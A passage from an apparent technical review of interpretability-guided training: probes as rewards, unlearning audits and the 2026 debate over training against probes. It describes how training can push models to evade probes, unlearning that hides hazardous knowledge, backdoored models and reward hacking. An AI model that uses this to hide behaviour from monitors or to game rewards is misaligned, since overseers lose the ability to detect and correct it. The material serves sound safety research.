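π*(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β)

Here π₀(y|x) is the starting model's probability of giving answer y to prompt x, and π* is the trained model's. Training multiplies each answer's probability by a factor that grows with its reward, then rescales the results to add up to 1.

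Suppose a model is equally likely to give a flattering answer or a plain one, and the two are equally good. Raters like flattery, so the flattering answer gets a reward of 1 and the plain one gets 0. With β = 1, the flattering answer's weight becomes 0.5 × e¹ = 1.36 and the plain one's stays at 0.5, so the flattering answer's probability rises from 50 percent to 1.36/1.86, or 73 percent.

If a probe or an SAE feature gives a score s for how flattering an answer is, the developer can subtract it:

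r′ = r − λs

If the flattering answer has a score of 1, the plain one has a score of 0, and λ = 1, both rewards are 0 and the probability returns to 50 percent. Bhalla and colleagues call this reward shaping.

The other remedies work similarly. Steering and inoculation prompting change the starting model's behavior during training. For example, if a prompt already makes the model flatter 73 percent of the time, and the training answers also flatter 73 percent of the time, the model does not learn to flatter more. Data filtering changes the data instead, by removing the examples in which flattery predicts the preferred answer.

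The account assumes that concepts are independent. Suppose the plain answer is warm, and the probe misclassifies its warmth as flattery and scores it 0.4. The flattering answer then gets a reward of 0 and the plain answer gets −0.4, and the flattering answer keeps a probability of 60 percent. The subtraction has penalised warmth, which the developer may have wanted, and left some of the flattery in place.

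To test the four remedies, the team planted five traits in Llama 3.1 8B: talking about goblins, cheerfulness, avoiding conflict, formality and overconfidence. For each trait, they rewrote the answers to 5 percent of the prompts in the supervised data to show it, and made the preferred answers show it for 5 percent of the prompts in the preference data. This was enough to teach the model each trait. In the goblin experiment, half of its answers on one set of tests mentioned goblins. Applying a remedy during preference training substantially reduced the traits in most cases. Filtering out individual tokens was less reliable for traits such as cheerfulness, which are spread over a whole answer.

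### What the Dolci data taught

Planted traits are easier to remove than real ones, so Bhalla and colleagues then studied Dolci, a public preference dataset used to train the OLMo 3 models. They grouped SAE features that often activated together and looked for groups that were more active on the preferred answers than on the rejected ones. These differences in activity predicted how training would change the model's answers, with an R² of 0.9 across the whole dataset and 0.58 for changes specific to certain kinds of prompt.

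Some of the preferred answers in Dolci complied with unsafe requests, and models trained on it became less likely to refuse harmful requests. The models also learned to flatter users who proposed speculative physics theories, write questionable fan fiction, recognise questions from well-known benchmarks, and add links, almost all of them invented, when discussing sensitive topics.

The remedies had mixed success on these behaviours. Reward shaping and token filtering worked best on formatting such as bold text, emoji and tables, but a remedy aimed at one kind of formatting usually reduced the others as well. SAE features were more selective than ordinary probes but removed less formatting overall. Rosser and Lee, however, found that even deleting every bold marker from their supervised data did not reduce bold text. This difference may be because preference training directly rewards whatever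 distinguishes the preferred answer from the rejected one, while supervised training may only bring out a style the model already has.

Reward shaping was the only remedy that fairly consistently made models refuse harmful requests more often without also refusing harmless ones more often. The team tested it on four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Increasing λ increased refusals beyond what the data alone would have produced, but somewhat reduced general ability. Inoculation prompting gave no consistent improvement. Steering towards refusal on the preferred answers weakened the effect of the refusal direction, as if training had counteracted the intervention. Steering on the rejected answers worked better.

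The narrower behaviours were harder to change. The team reported the best remedy it found for each of the four, but only the reduction in invented links was statistically significant. Filtering out the questionable fan fiction did not stop the model from learning to write it. The supervised data contained much more of the same material, so preference training may have strengthened a behaviour the model had already learned.

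### Effects and paths

These methods required different kinds of knowledge about the feature itself, but none required knowing the path by which the feature acts.

| Method | What the developer has to know |
|---|---|
| SHIFT | Which features affect the classifier, and what they represent |
| CAFT | Which directions represent the unwanted concept |
| GRASP | Which pattern dominates an ordinary fine-tuning update |
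| Preventative steering | A direction that produces the trait when added |
| Inoculation prompting | A prompt that produces the trait |
| Gradient routing | Which data to route, and where |
| Probe-based data attribution | A direction that matches the change in behaviour |
| Features as Rewards and reward shaping | A score that tracks the property |

SHIFT and preventative steering depend most directly on a feature's causal effect. A probe used as a reward only has to predict the grader's verdict accurately, including on the new kinds of answer that training produces, so it can read a direction that the model itself does not use. Goodfire showed that its direction could cause the behaviour, but ranked training examples by similarity alone.

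Knowing the circuit behind a behaviour might still help where these methods failed. When Chen and colleagues penalised a trait direction, the trait came to be expressed through other directions, and when Bhalla and colleagues steered along a refusal direction at one layer, training weakened that direction's effect. If a circuit included the other routes that could carry the same behaviour, a developer would know where else to intervene. To be worth the effort, this approach would have to work better than training on 100 benign answers or having a language model read the data.

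## Checking what training changed and whether the tools still work

A developer who trains a model to stop doing something usually tests the result by asking it questions. A better score shows that the model's answers have changed, but the mechanism behind the old answers may still be there. If a probe or feature guided the training, the developer also has to check that the probe or feature still measures what it did before.

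### Unlearning that leaves the knowledge in place

In the second part of their neuron study, Shone and Dunlap examined public models trained to forget the cybersecurity questions in WMDP, the test of hazardous knowledge whose biology questions Chen and colleagues used. On the usual test, where a model chooses A, B, C or D, some of these models scored close to the 25 percent expected from guessing. According to a Chinese press account, 凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), the team also removed the letters and compared the probabilities each model gave to the text of the four answers. Of 23 models, 14 still ranked the right answer first on most of the questions they had answered correctly before unlearning.

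The low scores had two main causes. Some methods, including those that looked best on the usual test, had created something like a backdoor, so that text about cybersecurity disrupted the model's later computation. Others let the answer form and then suppressed it in the last layers. Shone and Dunlap conclude that most of the methods they tested appear to hide hazardous knowledge instead of removing it.

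Hiding an answer still gives some protection if people can reach the model only through a company's interface, but much less if the weights are public, because anyone can then train the model further. The other nine models may also still contain the fact. If a model no longer ranks the right answer first, training may have removed the fact or only suppressed it more thoroughly.

Microsoft researchers found a similar gap by changing the questions. *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues, 2026) describes a controlled study in which standard tests suggested that models had forgotten certain facts, but new questions and strategic prompts recovered some of those facts. The highest recovery rate was 84.3 percent of tests, according to eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Study Finds AI Models Can Reveal Forgotten Facts* (2026).

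### Auditing a fine-tuned model through its neurons

Shone and Dunlap got more encouraging results when they compared each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original. The fine-tuned models had learned backdoors, emergent misalignment, or traits from seemingly unrelated data. Fine-tuning largely reused functions that the neurons had acquired in pretraining, so a description of a neuron written before fine-tuning can still be useful afterwards.

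The team then tested whether neurons could help an auditor find a planted behaviour. The auditor, Claude Opus 5.5, examined 68 LoRA updates without knowing what each had been trained to do. Ten were clean, and 58 contained a hidden behaviour, such as a false belief or a habit of exploiting the reward. The auditor examined each of the 58 three times with each set of tools, and the table gives 凤凰网's figures for these updates.

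| What the auditor could use | Correct diagnoses |
|---|---|
| The model's outputs | 40% |
| Outputs, plus steering along the directions that fine-tuning changed most | 61% |
| Both of these, plus neuron readings | 75% |

One model brought up Israeli food only if the year was 2027. The audit prompts never mentioned 2027, so the behaviour never appeared, but the auditor with neuron readings identified it all three times.

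Neuron readings added 14 points, while steering, which doesn't require interpreting neurons, added 21. The 75 percent figure also excludes the clean models, so it doesn't measure how often the auditor would raise a false alarm, a rate that would matter a great deal to a developer auditing a new model.

### Four ways to connect a probe to training

An auditing tool is harder to trust once training has used it as a target. Suppose a model gives a false answer with probability p, a probe gives that answer a score of s, and a true answer scores 0. The average penalty is p × s, and a small training step changes it by about

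s × (change in p) + p × (change in s)

The first term makes the false answer rarer, while the second changes the activations behind it so that the probe no longer detects it, even though the answer is just as common. If p is 0.5 and s is 0.8, the penalty is 0.4. Halving either reduces the penalty to 0.2, but only halving p helps the user. Goodfire's paper *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) gives the general form of this equation.

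If a developer backpropagates through the probe, gradients flow from the score into the activations, so training can use both terms. Lowering s is often easier.

Using the score as a reward removes the second term because reinforcement learning treats each score as a fixed number. Training then makes low-scoring answers more likely. But if the probe reads the activations of the model being trained, s can still drift as the weights change.

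Running the probe on a frozen copy of the original model prevents this drift, because the same text always gets the same score. Prasad and colleagues did this when they rewarded a model for correcting its hallucinations, and *Drop the Act* (2026) does the same to discourage reasoning steps that are only for show. The model can still learn to write text that the probe misjudges. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) reports that simple probes were very sensitive to answer length, and that models easily evaded them as answers grew longer during training. The team switched to a probe that learns which parts of an answer to weight most.

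Finally, a developer can retrain the probe repeatedly on the current model's activations. If training moves the concept to a new direction, the concept then goes undetected only until the next version of the probe finds it there. However, training may eventually push the concept into a form that no probe can read.

### The dispute of February 2026

Goodfire's essay on intentional model design started an argument about whether anyone should use interpretability in training. Critics want to keep interpretability as an independent test. If a model's outputs look good because training rewarded good-looking outputs, an investigator can still examine its written reasoning and its activations. If training has targeted the activations as well, finding no problem there may only mean that training has hidden it. Some critics call training on interpretability "the most forbidden technique", the title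 of a 2025 essay by Zvi Mowshowitz.

Some of the criticism was about incentives. One critic objected to the prospect of Goodfire selling such methods to frontier AI companies. Another expected companies to adopt any method that seemed to work and, until someone proved otherwise, to assume that it did not conceal problems.

Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replied that the research is reasonable. Nanda argued that every training method optimises some proxy for good behaviour, and that whether a model's internals are a worse proxy than its outputs should be tested by experiment. Using internals might also make some goals easier to specify, such as behaving well for reasons other than being watched. Interpretability covers many tools, so training that breaks a linear probe may leave others working.

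Nanda considered some versions riskier than others. If a probe stays frozen, a developer can probably train a new one afterwards. Retraining the probe every 100 steps puts much more pressure on the model to become unreadable, though Nanda guessed it would also make the method more effective. Nanda was less worried about methods that do not send gradients through the probe. One critic disagreed, expecting reinforcement learning to teach a model to evade many probes at once and backpropagation to defeat only the one in use.

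Nanda also doubted that researchers yet had much of a test to protect, since they had no lie detector that Nanda trusted. Anthropic had only recently begun to mention interpretability in its system cards, the reports it publishes with new models, and Nanda considered those uses experimental and not decisive. Three months later, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues described using natural-language autoencoders in the audit of Claude Opus 4.6. The critics will have more reason to protect such audits as they become more useful.

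Goodfire agreed that simply backpropagating through a probe fails. It also rejected deleting a concept's direction from the gradient when the model is learning that concept from the data, because the model will learn to represent it another way. Its principle is "not fighting backprop", which means making the desired behaviour easier to learn than the undesired one. Nanda similarly argued that an intervention only has to be harder to break than the desired behaviour is to learn.

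As evidence, Goodfire cited its hallucination probe, which still worked on the trained model after billions of tokens of reinforcement learning. Prasad and colleagues used the reward probes to choose the best of 32 corrections, and the choices were about equally good whether the probes were run on the original model's activations or the trained model's. This check used a single training run, and the team accepts that further optimisation could change the result. The result is good evidence specifically for running the probes on a frozen copy during training, since that method put no direct pressure on the trained model's activations.

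One critic replied that the pressure would move to parts of the model that nobody had labelled correctly. Cognitive Revolution's *Don't Fight Backprop*, an interview with Goodfire's founders, reports in its introduction that they called the methods immature and said developers probably shouldn't use them on frontier models yet.

People also disagreed about how hard adding probes to frontier training would be. Nanda expected companies to resist because their training systems are highly optimised and mistakes are expensive. A critic thought the work would take a few days at most, since a developer only has to run the model, apply the probe and add its score to the reward. Nanda conceded that this version would be only fairly annoying to build, and later pointed out that developers have already used something similar, since a reward model with a linear layer on top is much like a probe. Nanda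 expected regular retraining to be a more serious complication, but the critic disagreed. If the critic is right, engineering difficulty will not delay adoption for long.

### What experiments have found since

In September 2026, *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* tested the version that Nanda considered riskiest. The team backpropagated through probes for harmfulness in two models that readily complied with harmful requests, and through probes for dishonesty in a third. A separate penalty kept each model's behaviour on ordinary prompts close to the original.

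Frozen probes failed as critics had predicted. The probe penalty fell to zero, but the models kept complying with harmful requests. When the team updated the probes after every training step, harmful compliance fell substantially. Honesty under pressure, measured by whether the model contradicted beliefs it had stated earlier, rose from 47 percent to between 63 and 75 percent, depending on the type of probe.

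The team then trained new linear probes on the finished models. The next table gives their AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1.

| Model and property | Before training | After training against one linear probe | After training against a group of nonlinear probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, harmfulness | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
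| Llama 3 8B, harmfulness | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Qwen3 14B, dishonesty | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

As Nanda had expected, updating the probes made the method more effective, and new probes worked on the models trained against frozen probes. Updating the probes did not cause the feared loss of readability in these runs. However, the harmfulness figures come from a dataset of existing answers with known labels. A probe that recognises harmful text there might still miss a harmful aim that the model does not state.

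The changes in behaviour were also not quite what a developer would want. At most 1 percent of the models' answers to harmful prompts were explicit refusals. When asked how to make a bomb, the trained Llama model took "bomb" to mean a delicious dish and gave a recipe for chicken fajitas. Many answers, especially from Mistral, were garbled, though answers stayed coherent after the honesty training.

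Fel and colleagues compare the arrangements most directly, using models with up to 32 billion parameters. One experiment tested reward hacking, where a model earns its reward without doing the task properly. Sending gradients through the probe's score suppressed the hacking but badly damaged the original probe, though a new linear probe could still detect the hacking. Without those gradients, the original probe remained largely reliable. For harmfulness, rewards from a frozen copy led to less harmful answers than continuously updated probes did at the same level of general ability, and the trained model was easier to monitor.

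This supports Nanda's view of gradients and Goodfire's preference for a frozen copy, though Goodfire has a commercial interest in the result. The critics are mainly concerned about much more capable models trained for much longer, which neither paper tested.

### Recalibrating and replacing the probe

Probes can become outdated even when nobody trains against them. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026), ordinary reinforcement learning on a coding task lowered a frozen probe's score from 0.864 to 0.714, while the score of a probe refitted at each checkpoint fell only to 0.792. Developers therefore need to recheck the tools after any substantial training.

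Sometimes a probe needs only a new cutoff after training. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) used a probe that gives a positive score when a problem's answer is derivable. After reinforcement learning, derivable problems scored between 22 and 27 on average in ten of the runs, but underivable ones also averaged between 2 and 13. With its original cutoff of 0, the probe therefore classified a typical problem of either kind as derivable. It still ranked the problems well, with an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.99, so a higher cutoff would correct most of the errors.

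When a new cutoff is not enough, the developer has to find out whether the concept has moved, changed form or disappeared. Fel and colleagues propose five levels of monitoring, each allowing more of the original probe to change.

| Level | What the developer tries | What success shows if the earlier levels failed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The original probe | The probe still works |
| 2 | A new linear probe at the same layer | The concept has moved to another direction |
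| 3 | A new nonlinear probe at the same layer | The concept is there, but no single direction reveals it |
| 4 | A probe at another layer | The concept is still readable elsewhere in the model |
| 5 | Another model that reads the input or output | The text reveals the concept, whatever the model's activations contain |

A small example shows how a concept can pass from level 2 to level 3. Suppose two activations, a and b, are each equally likely to be 1 or −1. They are equal when the concept is present and opposite when it is absent. Each averages 0 whether or not the concept is present, so a linear probe can do no better than chance. But a later layer can compute the product ab, which is 1 when the concept is present and −1 when it is absent.

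Fel and colleagues saw this happen in an image model trained to tell land birds from water birds. Every land bird in the training data appeared against land and every water bird against water, so the model could succeed by looking at the background. The team tried to erase background information from one layer with a standard method. The original probe's AUROC fell to 0.44 and a new linear probe reached only 0.59, but a nonlinear probe scored above 0.98. Two layers later, linear probes worked again. A developer who stopped at level 2 would have wrongly concluded that the information was gone.

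### Checks to run after an intervention

A developer should choose at least one tool before training and reserve it for testing. A second linear probe fitted to the same data is a poor choice because it is likely to fail along with the first. Candidates include neurons, which can be analysed without labelled examples, and natural-language autoencoders. Goodfire suggests using tools that need little compute during training and slower, more thorough ones afterwards, but acknowledges that tools with shared assumptions about how models represent concepts could all fail together. The reserved tool also loses its independence if the developer keeps retraining until the model passes, because this selects for models that pass the test even though no gradient goes through the tool.

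The test inputs have to differ from the training inputs in form as well as wording. Models that had undergone unlearning looked safe when they had to answer by choosing a letter, but much less safe when the letters were removed. Someone should also read a sample of the answers, because garbled text can get a perfect score for harmlessness.

A probe can show that a model still carries some information, but not whether the model uses it. To find that out, a developer can search for the circuit again in the trained model, since fine-tuning may have moved it. The developer needs to run several searches on each model, before and after training, using a different sample of prompts each time, because circuits can differ a great deal between samples even when the model has not changed. The developer should also ablate the old circuit in the trained model. If the trained skill collapses, the model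 still depends on the old parts.

Further fine-tuning tests whether the change will last. In 2024, Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger retrained unlearned models on some of the facts they were supposed to have forgotten, then tested them on other forgotten facts that the models could not work out from the first set. Accuracy returned to 88 percent of its level before unlearning. It helps to compare the unlearned model with one that never saw the facts, because if the unlearned model picks them up much faster, it probably never lost them. Harmless fine-tuning is also worth testing, since developers often adapt a model again after a safety intervention.

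Trying to undo the change can also be informative. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* applied a standard refusal-removal method to its finished models. In an ordinary Llama 3 8B, this method raised the harmfulness score from 0.09 to 0.76 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the models trained with continuously updated probes, the change in score ranged from −0.03 to +0.07. However, these models rarely refused in the first place, so the method had little to remove. An attack designed for their evasive answers might work better.
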